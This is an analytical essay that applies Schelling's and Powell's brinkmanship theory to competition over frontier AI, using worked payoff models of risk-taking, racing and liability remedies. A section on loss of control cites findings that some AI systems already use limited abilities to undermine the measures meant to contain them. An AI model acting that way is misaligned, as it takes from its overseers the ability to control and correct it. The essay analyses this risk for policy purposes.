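# Frontier AI competition as a contest in risk-taking: Schelling's brinkmanship applied to the AI race

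## Schelling on shared danger as a threat

Brinkmanship is deliberately creating a risk of disaster for both sides of a dispute so that the other side gives way to end the danger. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) worked out its logic around 1960, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other but neither could gain by doing so. Scholars of international politics have used his account ever since to explain how nuclear powers coerce each other without fighting.

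Companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence. Some of the people leading this work think it could end in catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes three dangers for the United States in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The country could lose the race, it could provoke a war that turns nuclear, or AI itself could win and all of humanity lose. The last danger would fall on both Washington and Beijing, whichever was ahead. If each advance in AI adds to this shared danger, could a country press ahead to put pressure on its rival as well as to win the race?

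### The trouble with threatening mutual destruction

Some threats are credible without any effort to make them so. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarked that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. Their doubt was reasonable, because if the Soviet army attacked Western Europe, an American nuclear strike would invite a strike on American cities in return. A president who had threatened such a strike would have good reason to reconsider when the time came to order it, and Soviet leaders could foresee this.

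The credibility of a threat has little to do with the size of the threatened harm, or even with who would suffer more. A threat that would ruin the person making it can still work if the other side believes it, just as a pedestrian can stop a truck by walking in front of it.

One remedy is to give up the choice in advance. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to plan for a fight. Another remedy is to look slightly mad. Schelling cites a character in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives in his jacket and the police believe he would set them off. Both remedies have limits for a nuclear power. Few opponents will believe it has bound itself to national suicide over a minor provocation, and a government that has to look responsible in its foreign policy cannot seem impetuous for long.

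### A smaller threat made out of chance

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, had already proposed scaling the threat down instead, by making the disaster possible rather than certain. His seventh chapter gives the arithmetic. Suppose a rival gets 0 by complying with a demand, gains 1 by defying it without disaster, and loses 9 if disaster strikes. If defiance brings disaster with probability *p*, its expected value is (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*. Compliance is therefore the better choice whenever *p* exceeds 10%. Formal models of brinkmanship start from this threshold, the rival's critical risk.

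Even a believable threat of certain disaster can be a bad choice, because threats sometimes fail. The rival may misread the message or have no control over its own forces. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival defies the demand whatever the threat, and that the threatener gains 1 from compliance, gets 0 from unpunished defiance and loses 9 in a disaster. A threat of certain disaster is then worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1, which is worse than making no threat. A threat of an 11% chance of disaster is worth about 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, but the structure of the argument is Schelling's. The best threat in this setting is the smallest one that works. Schelling admitted that this result depends on a rather special assumption, that the chance of failure stays the same whatever the size of the threat. If a bigger risk would sway more opponents, a bigger threat may be better.

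A second reason for restraint, which matters more here, is that some threats begin to come true as soon as someone makes them. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. Speeding impresses the hitchhiker when words alone would not, but the car may crash before he has time to comply, so the driver can only use a danger he is willing to face himself.

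### Why the threatener must not hold all the controls

The arithmetic does not specify who decides whether the disaster happens. If the threatener decides after the rival has defied the demand, the threat is no more credible than before. A threatener who says it *may* retaliate admits that it still has a choice, and the rival will expect it to choose not to. Schelling's eighth chapter, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", therefore describes a threat that may or may not be carried out, where even the threatener cannot be altogether sure which will happen.

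Schelling's purest illustration is an imaginary black box with a roulette wheel inside. The owner shows the rival that the wheel will spin once a day, that each spin has a known probability of starting a total war, and that only the rival's compliance will stop it. The owner never has to decide on war. The owner only has to start the box and leave it running, which is far easier to believe of a sane government.

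Schelling thought that crises between nuclear powers contain a rough equivalent of such a box. Radar operators see false alarms, officers with delegated authority act on their own judgment, and each side misjudges what the other has committed itself to. A cabinet's hurried decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. The danger has to be real, so a government must do something, such as sending troops or widening the area of a conflict, that leaves everyone a little less sure that events will stay under control. It cannot just tell its enemy that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

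The hazard is the chance that disaster strikes in the next step, given that it has not struck yet. Small hazards add up over repeated steps. With a hazard of 2% a step, the chance of getting through ten steps unharmed is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the chance of disaster is about 18%. Survival so far is also weak evidence of safety. Schelling compared a state that provokes a crisis and escapes war to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and learned very little about whether the game is dangerous.

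Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that grows steeper towards the chasm. The footing is uneven, so neither the climber nor the onlookers know exactly how great the risk of slipping is. Two rivals stand on the slope, roped together. One can frighten the other by taking a few steps down, because those steps raise the chance that both fall despite their best efforts. If the brink were the cliff edge people tend to imagine, where one can stand, look down and decide whether to jump, a rival could only threaten to jump, and no one would believe it. Similarly, the driver in the hitchhiker's case would have nothing to threaten with if the car were perfectly safe at every speed below sixty and certain to leave the road at exactly sixty. Anyone applying the theory to AI therefore has to consider whether the danger rises gradually, like the slope, or all at once, like the cliff.

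In "The Manipulation of Risk", the third chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called contests of this kind competition in risk-taking. The side willing to bear more shared risk wins, and it need not be the stronger side. Moving first doesn't guarantee a win, because the opponent may hold firm in the hope that the first mover loses its nerve. In a footnote, Schelling claimed only that raising the risk replaces a situation the opponent would have won by default with one in which both sides have something to fear.

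Schelling also observed in the 1960 text that such a threat may exist even if the side posing it does not realise it. Commanders put forces on alert in a crisis because they want to be ready, but the alert makes an accidental war more likely, which may frighten the enemy into caution. This pressure can be unintended, although brinkmanship in the strict sense is deliberate. Governments also have good reasons to keep quiet about it, since few would want to advertise that they might blunder into a war. We therefore cannot conclude that an action does not work as a threat just because no one describes it as one.

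### Cuba, October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the standard example. American reconnaissance flights had found Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction on the island, and on 22 October President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" and demanded the removal of the missiles. He sent the fleet to sea rather than threatening to start a nuclear war if the missiles stayed. By Schelling's account, the Soviet government then had about forty-eight hours to tell its steamers whether to seek a collision. A clash between ships could lead towards nuclear war even if neither government wanted one.

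Kennedy also made a threat of the older sort, declaring that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling noted that this probably contradicted the administration's doctrine of responding in proportion to the provocation. But he did not dismiss the threat, because even if Kennedy had promised moderation, a single nuclear explosion in North America could have set off a general war. Even a responsible government cannot guarantee how it will behave in every circumstance.

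The general worry proved justified. On 27 October Soviet air-defence officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without an order from Moscow, killing its pilot. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The sequence fits the theory well because the danger grew through steps that neither leader had chosen, and both then hurried to end it. But the crisis is a poor test of who wins such contests. The United States had far more naval power around Cuba and a much larger nuclear arsenal, so we would expect about the same outcome if strength alone had settled it. The United States also made concessions, although it is supposed to have won.

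### What brinkmanship is not

Writers on nuclear strategy often compare such crises to Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. In the one-shot version, each driver chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets −1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −9. If one driver is certain to go straight, the other does best to swerve, so a driver gains by committing first and visibly, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If neither can commit, there is an equilibrium in which each goes straight one time in nine, and they crash about once in eighty-one games.

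The chance in that result comes entirely from each driver not knowing what the other has chosen. If they crash, both have chosen not to swerve. In brinkmanship, the contest unfolds over time. Each side watches the other and can back down at any moment, but disaster may come while both are still looking for a way out. Throwing away the steering wheel settles a game of Chicken, but a side that can no longer turn back on the slope must rely on its rival to retreat before they both slip.

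Schelling also distinguished deterrence, which keeps a rival from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes a rival do something or stop doing it. Deterrence can mean laying a minefield and waiting, possibly for ever, whereas compellence usually requires starting the punishment and continuing it until the rival acts, so the threatener must be able to bear it in the meantime. A small continuing risk therefore suits compellence well, while certain disaster would be useless to a side that has to set it off first. Compellence also needs a deadline and a credible assurance that the pressure will end once the rival complies. The Cuban quarantine combined deterrence and compellence. Schelling saw something of a deterrent in it because the fleet took up its position and left the next move to Moscow, but the demand that the missiles leave was compellent. He considered attempts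 to halt something already under way close to compellence, and a demand that a rival slow an existing AI programme would be an attempt of this kind.

### From nuclear war to loss of control

The shared disaster in Schelling's cases is a general war, and its counterpart for AI is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the same definition because that definition covers only catastrophic cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, and active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine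 the measures meant to contain them.

The 2% hazard is an aid to reasoning, not an estimate, because nobody has measured the actual hazard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree greatly about how likely loss of control is, and the systems of early 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level loss of control would require. The August *Singapore Consensus* found that some systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios, but treated this as evidence about component abilities rather than as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

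In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the danger with two competing developers. In their model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so no further danger arises once all development stops. The hazard depends only on how far the leader has got, and it never falls as the technology advances. A developer that stops while its rival carries on therefore removes none of the danger. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Moscow could reduce the risk by turning its own ships around.

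There are three main views of what kind of contest shared danger creates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models AI as a race for a prize in which danger slows neither side, because a disaster would strike each side whether or not it was the one that ran ahead. A second view applies Schelling's logic directly and treats AI progress as a bargaining tool, where each advance raises a risk that both sides share and the side that tolerates less of it gives way. A third view, which Fudenberg and Koh's work supports, is that rivals would stop together once the danger is high enough relative to the gains, if each could see the other stop and trust it to act rationally.

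## How much risk each side will bear

If rivals in AI do bargain through shared danger, as the second view holds, the outcome depends on how much danger each will accept. For any one side, this follows from three values. Call W the value of prevailing, C the value of giving way and D the value of disaster. Suppose a side expects its rival to yield unless disaster comes first, and disaster comes first with probability *r*. Holding out is then worth (1 − *r*)W + *r*D, while giving way is worth C for certain. Holding out is the better choice as long as

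*r* < (W − C)/(W − D)

The fraction on the right is the side's critical risk. The numerator is what the side gains by prevailing instead of giving way, and the denominator is the gap between its best and worst outcomes.

With the payoffs from Schelling's arithmetic (1 for prevailing, 0 for giving way and −9 for disaster), side A has the same critical risk of 10%. Side B values victory and disaster as A does, but giving way is worth 0.5 to it, so its critical risk is 0.5/10, or 5%. If the chance of disaster is 7%, holding out is worth 0.93 − 0.63 = 0.3 to either side. A prefers that to the 0 it would get by giving way, but B prefers its 0.5, so B yields and A prevails. B yields because it has less to lose by conceding, even though it is no weaker than A and fears the disaster no more.

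A worse disaster lowers both critical risks without changing who gives way. With D at −99, A would bear a risk of 1% and B a risk of 0.5%. If A could instead offer B terms worth 0.8 at little cost to itself, B's critical risk would fall to 2%, and A could prevail with much less danger to both. Kennedy's promises about Cuba and Turkey similarly made it easier for Khrushchev to withdraw by giving him something to show for it.

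### When both sides know who will hold out longer

Between 1987 and 1990, the political scientist Robert Powell turned these ideas into a formal theory of nuclear crises. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell 1987) models a crisis under mutually assured destruction as a series of moves by states that lack information about each other. This gave resolve and critical risk a firmer basis in game theory. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) sets out the logic in a simpler form and defines resolve as (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the payoff to prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of disaster. This is the same as the critical risk, with the losses written as costs.

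If both sides know who is more resolute, there is no crisis. Suppose B knows that A will outlast it. B can yield now and get 0.5, or hold out and yield later. If it holds out until the accumulated risk reaches 4%, its expected value is (0.96 × 0.5) − (0.04 × 9) = 0.12. B does better by yielding at once, so neither side runs any risk. B needs to know only that A's critical risk is higher than its own, not the exact figure.

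Danger therefore comes from not knowing the other side's resolve. Each side may think it is more resolute and press on, hoping the other will back down. Powell varied one state's belief about how tough its opponent was and found that the risk of disaster was low when the opponent seemed weak, rose as it became harder to judge which side was tougher, and fell again once the opponent clearly seemed tougher.

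The theory does not require leaders to be reckless, although some critics have read it that way. Richard Betts, who studied Cold War nuclear crises, called Schelling's strategy a "risk-maximizing approach". Powell replied that states in brinkmanship models are reluctant to raise the risk and even more reluctant to give way. He thought the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis fitted this account. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials believed war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of this, and consciously used that risk to influence Moscow.

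### How the bidding proceeds

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the winner and the loser both pay the lower bid. Each side's bid is the most risk it will run before quitting. Both sides face the same danger until one of them quits, so both run the risk that the lower bidder was willing to accept. If A would hold out until the accumulated risk reached 6% and B until it reached 2%, A wins and both have run a risk of 2%. A state that knows its rival will bid more should bid nothing, since the loser runs as much risk as the winner.

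Without that knowledge, each side must repeatedly decide whether to hold on a little longer. Suppose the next step carries a 1% hazard, and a side plans to give way after it if the rival still has not yielded. A risks losing 9 to gain 1, so the step is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 9% chance of yielding during it. B risks losing 9.5 to gain 0.5, so B needs a chance of about 19%.

Suppose each side thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is soft, meaning that it yields with probability one half at each step, and a 60% chance that it never yields. The rival then has a 20% chance of yielding in the first step, which is enough for both sides to hold on. After neither yields, the chance that the rival is soft falls to 25%, and the chance that it yields in the second step falls to 12.5%. That is still enough for A to hold on but not for B, so B yields. By then the two sides have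 run a 1% risk, well below the critical risk of either.

Different beliefs can reverse the result. Suppose A initially believes there is a 20% chance that B is soft, while B believes there is a 60% chance that A is. Both hold on for the first step. Before the second, A thinks B has less than a 6% chance of yielding, so A quits. B puts A's chance of yielding at 21% and would have carried on. B prevails, even though A would bear twice as much risk as B for a certain win.

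These beliefs are assumed, whereas in a full game-theoretic model each side's beliefs must be consistent with the other's strategy. The result still holds under that requirement. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, showed that the state with the greatest resolve may not prevail, and that a state may even become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases. He concluded that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading. He extended the analysis in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of his 1990 book on deterrence.

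States usually run far less risk than they would be willing to bear. A state's resolve is the most it would risk for a certain victory. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because running more risk would make victory somewhat more likely but not certain.

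Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, calculated how long each side holds on when the danger builds continuously. Each side has a private estimate of its gain from prevailing. Suppose this gain is equally likely to be anything from zero to a fifth of the gap between conceding and disaster, and that it is a ninth of that gap for A and a nineteenth for B. By their formula, B quits once the accumulated risk reaches about 0.8%, while A would hold on until about 5%. Over all possible pairs of opponents, the chance of disaster is about 3%, rising to about 6% if the range of possible gains doubles. Higher stakes make both sides hold on longer, and both may end up worse off.

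A very resolute side may plan to bear more accumulated risk than its critical risk. In the same example, a side with a critical risk of 15% would hold on until the accumulated risk reached 22%. This is rational because critical risk applies to a single gamble that the side is sure to win if no disaster happens. In a contest of many small steps, a side can ignore the risk it has already survived and judge only whether the next step is worth taking. The resolute side also expects, at the outset, that most opponents will quit much sooner.

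Sorokin and Winter find that if both sides start out alike, disaster becomes less likely when each learns more accurately what it would gain by winning. Sides that learn they have little to gain quit earlier, and those that learn they have much to gain hold on longer. The early quitters matter more because one concession is enough to end the contest. But if the sides start out unequal, better information for just one of them can increase the danger. Powell had also found that reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable. Openness between rivals may therefore calm a confrontation or make it more dangerous, depending on who learns what.

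The economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that disaster need not become more likely when danger grows faster. If it grows twice as fast, both sides quit sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. This depends on both sides knowing how fast the danger grows. If they underestimate it, they will stay in too long.

### More power brings more risk

In these models a state can only hold on or quit, and its military strength plays no part. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, thought this was a serious omission, because leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. Sending more forces makes a state more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes events more likely to get out of control. Similarly, an advance in AI can improve a developer's chance of winning the race while adding to the shared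 danger of losing control.

In Powell's model, the challenger first chooses how much power to use, which determines its chance of winning a conventional conflict. The defender then chooses how much nuclear risk the conflict will carry. As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 1 to the challenger, losing or backing out is worth 0, and disaster is worth −9. Suppose also that a force with a chance *p* of winning creates a 0.1*p*² risk of disaster, so doubling the chance of winning quadruples the risk.

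| Chance of winning if disaster is avoided | Risk of disaster | Expected value to the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.6% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.26 |
| 75% | 5.6% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 10% | 0 |

The challenger does best with a force that gives it about a 51% chance of winning and a 2.6% risk of disaster. Beyond that point, the added danger outweighs the added chance of victory. Overwhelming force would guarantee victory if no disaster happened, yet it would be worth no more to the challenger than not mounting a challenge. Powell had presented an earlier version of the model in a lecture. In his abstract for it, in the Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), he describes this calculation as the one a challenger makes when both sides know that the challenger is more resolute.

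If the defender is known to be more resolute, the challenger has to hold back more of its force. Suppose the defender can triple the risk that any force creates. If the challenger sends a force with a 51% chance of winning, the defender could raise the risk to nearly 8%. The challenger would back out at anything above 5.4%, so the defender would win the contest of resolve. If the challenger sends a force with a 35% chance of winning, the defender could raise the risk only to 3.7%, which the challenger would just accept. The challenger therefore sends the smaller force, and the defender gains nothing by raising the risk.

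This logic underlies the main result of *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, which is that the challenger uses less power the more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side. But this restraint depends on the challenger having some idea of the balance of resolve. According to the Saltzman Institute abstract, uncertainty about resolve can lead to crises in which the challenger uses a great deal of power and both states run a high risk.

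A sharper trade-off between power and risk can also make the challenger more cautious. If every level of force in the example created twice as much risk, the challenger would settle for a 27% chance of winning, and the risk it ran would fall from 2.6% to 1.4%. In Powell's model, a sharper trade-off makes very violent conflict less likely but lower-level conflict more likely. He presents this as a formal version of the stability–instability paradox, the idea that the stability of the nuclear balance and the frequency of smaller wars are linked.

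The model depends on two assumptions that the political scientist Peter Schram has challenged. One is that the defender can set the level of nuclear risk openly and credibly, without changing its chance of winning the conventional fight. In the *Appendix For "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), Schram suggests that setting the risk this way would be something like changing the alert level of nuclear forces, but he points out that a defender might claim to have adopted dangerous procedures when it had not. Bluffing with troops on the ground is harder, but troops change the conventional balance as well as the risk.

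The other assumption is that more force always means more risk. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that the danger depends on how long the fighting lasts, and that evenly matched armies fight longest. With parameters from one of his illustrations, a conflict between equals has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, that risk falls to about 3.5%, because the conflict is likely to end sooner. Schram thinks Powell's model can explain restraint in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, but not why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly and forcefully. He does not rule out that a large opening attack would itself raise the danger.

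Whether extra power adds to the risk may therefore depend on how it is used. *Threading the Needle* (2025) makes a related argument about coercion between nuclear powers. A challenger can manage the trade-off better if it has a limited conventional option, meaning one that can succeed militarily without escalating to a level the challenger wants to avoid.

### What past nuclear crises show

Two statistical studies in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states from about twenty crises, counting each pair of opponents twice, once from each side's point of view. He found that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to prevail, and that political stakes also mattered. In his later chapter *The Correlates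 of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which also uses 52 pairings, he reports that states with nuclear superiority were more than ten times as likely as their inferior opponents to achieve their basic goals.

Kroenig argued within brinkmanship theory that nuclear superiority helps a state because it increases the risk the state will run. A state with the larger arsenal might expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so disaster is less bad for it. If disaster were worth −7 to A instead of −9, A's critical risk would rise from 10% to 12.5%. But both sides can usually see a large difference in arsenals, and if they can also tell what it means for resolve, the weaker side should give way before a crisis begins. Kroenig's result therefore fits the theory best if other things, such as the stakes, leave the two sides unsure which is more resolved.

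Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied threats instead of crises, collecting more than 200 militarised compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 by states with and without nuclear weapons. They found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states, even after allowing for possible selection effects. In their theory, a compellent threat works if the threatener can take what it wants by force or can punish the target with few consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the user.

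The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, and he counted a success whenever a state achieved its basic goals, which could include keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with all others and counted only attempts to make a target change its behaviour. They accepted that nuclear weapons may still help a state to deter. A larger arsenal may help a state stand firm in a crisis while doing little to make others obey its demands.

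Each study also has its own weakness. Kroenig's 52 observations contain much less information than 52 independent cases would, because they come from so few crises and one side's success is often the other's failure. Changing a few disputed judgments about who won could alter the result. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reopened the question of whether having a larger arsenal than its opponent's gives a state greater resolve. If each state could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike, extra warheads might make little difference to D. Sechser and Fuhrmann have many more cases, but much of their comparison is with threats from non-nuclear states, which may have wanted different things from different targets.

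Both studies have a deeper problem, which is that states choose which crises to enter and when to leave them. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that the states still in a crisis as it escalates are likely to have similar levels of commitment and capability. Powell's models predict the same. If one side is clearly more resolute, the other never challenges it, and there is no crisis to record. Superiority could therefore have a large effect on world politics even if studies find only a small effect on the outcomes of crises.

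Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, distinguish nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. Brinkmanship fits crises in which those incentives are weak and control is poor. A dataset that mixes these with other kinds of crisis can show who tended to win, but not whether the loser gave way because of the shared risk.

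The record is even less informative about the size of the risk. None of these crises ended in nuclear war. But if we treat them as twenty independent trials with the same chance of nuclear war, a 14% chance in each would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. The crises could therefore have been very dangerous or carried almost no risk.

Statistics on outcomes also leave out how leaders behave under pressure. The formal models treat resolve as a number that each side knows or can estimate for itself, and they treat chance as outside the leaders' control. The political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott question both assumptions in work they discuss with other scholars in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). They argue that a person can often still choose whether to escalate, and that emotion can make this choice unpredictable. Leaders differ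 in how much risk they tolerate, how well they control their emotions and how they recover from setbacks.

Pauly and McDermott argue that even a leader with full authority over the weapons can leave something to chance, because neither the leader nor the opponent can be sure what that leader will do when frightened, angry or exhausted. The danger need not come from a false alarm or an officer acting alone. They do not measure how often this kind of danger has decided a crisis. It also makes critical risk harder to estimate in advance, since the values a government assigns to winning and giving way at the start of a crisis may not be the ones its leader acts on several days later.

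## The view that AI is a race for a prize

On the view that AI is a race for a prize, developers and governments accept danger in order to move faster. A racing developer would be happy to have no danger at all, whereas a state practising brinkmanship wants its rival to notice the danger. Critical risk is a useful idea only if a side can escape the danger by giving way, and a side that drops out of an AI race is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

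The view is most persuasive if the first side to reach some decisive capability takes nearly everything. Suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work, would give its first owner lasting military and economic dominance. A government that expects its rival to build AGI regardless can then expect that, if it holds back, the rival will either succeed and dominate it or fail and cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. By racing, it at least has a chance of winning. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the risk of extinction under these conditions as a terrifying "cost of doing business".

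"Racing to the precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early formal version of this view. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions make disaster less likely but reduce the team's chance of being first. In "Competitive development of dangerous technologies" (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn points out that only one team can succeed in this model, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. A careful team that loses therefore gains nothing from its precautions.

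### Why the size of the disaster drops out

The finance scholar David Tan states the view most starkly. In the May 2026 draft of his paper, he models AI as a preemption race, in which each side moves earlier than it would like because being second is worth little.

Either of two sides can deploy AGI first and become the leader, which leaves the other as the follower. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and is worth V. The follower gets a share S of this value and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned, and the resulting catastrophe costs each side D. The expected payoffs are:

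Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

To find the point at which a side is indifferent between leading and following, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out. That leaves

V = I/[(1 − 2S)π]

Once AGI is worth more than this, each side would rather lead than follow, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

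Suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and let I = 1 and π = 0.5. Each side then wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 2. If it is worth 50 and D is 100, the leader expects 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and the follower expects −50. Both expect a loss, but the leader's is smaller by 24. If D rises to 1,000, the leader expects −476 and the follower −500, so the difference is still 24.

When D is 100, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 2 to 102, the "suicide region". Within it, each side deploys to avoid coming second even though it expects to lose by deploying. A worse disaster widens the region, which runs from 2 to 1,002 when D is 1,000.

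Tan contrasts this with a government considering a nuclear first strike. In that case π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. If the government holds back, both countries survive, which Tan counts as roughly 0. The prize must then be worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π

for a strike to make sense. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, this threshold rises from 102 to 1,002 as D goes from 100 to 1,000, while the threshold for deploying AGI stays at 2.

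These nuclear figures equal the values at which deploying AGI would be worthwhile in itself. The loss from disaster enters the attacker's and the deployer's payoffs in the same way, so the contrast comes entirely from what happens to a side that waits. Tan cites Powell's brinkmanship models when he makes the comparison, but those models describe states raising a shared risk step by step, not deciding whether to launch a surprise attack.

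The cancellation also depends on both sides being equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 45%. With D at 100, letting the rival go first would add 5 to the expected loss from catastrophe, which is more than the cost of deploying. The developer would then want to lead even if the prize were worth nothing, and a larger D would strengthen that incentive. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". He finds this reasoning in how Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have justified their companies' work. If each developer believes it is the safest, they all hurry, even though most of them must be wrong about being the safest.

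### Liability, a shared prize and smaller disasters

D cancels out because both sides bear it, so Tan looks for a cost that only the leader would bear. He proposes that developers put a large sum into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment, and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply before any catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to pay or collect it.

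Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2D, because each of the two sides would lose D in the catastrophe. In the example, where D is 100, a deposit of 200 raises the threshold for deployment from 2 to 202, the point at which deployment benefits the two sides together. He admits that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But a smaller deposit still helps; for example, a deposit of 20 would raise the threshold to 22.

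His formula charges the deposit only when the AGI turns out to be misaligned, although he says a developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose the deposit, 100 would have the same effect as 200 does in the formula. The greater difficulty is that no authority has the power to demand the deposit from both Washington and Beijing.

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. Under a "windfall clause", both sides would agree in advance that the winner gives part of its gains to the loser. If the shares are equal, neither side has any reason to hurry. But the clause achieves little unless the shares are nearly equal. In the same example, promising the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 2 to 4, and promising 45% raises it to 20. Raising it to 202 takes a share of about 49.5%. This is because deployment costs so little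 compared with the prize that even a small advantage from leading is worth racing for.

Tan is less hopeful about monitoring on its own. A leader that sees its rival is years behind has time to stop and work on safety. But a follower that sees the leader is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

Tan predicts that, contrary to what some people expect, a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not persuade governments to slow down unless it was bad enough to make them adopt remedies like his. A warning shot might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on when they deploy, unless each side believes it is the safer one, in which case a larger D would make them deploy sooner.

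Tan does not consider that a warning shot could also lower both sides' estimates of π. This would reduce the advantage of leading, because a misaligned AGI brings its developer no prize. If AGI is worth 50 and π falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the advantage falls from 24 to 11.5, though both sides would still race in this example.

### When a larger danger changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a large enough danger can make restraint possible. In their model, developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only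 one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost *c*.

As an invented example, let A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.2. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is small and when it is large.

| This country's pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
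| Accelerated | Baseline | 74 | 44 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 20 |

If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), or 24, but brings on the shared cost *c*. If *c* is below 24, accelerating is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each at the baseline, which is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title.

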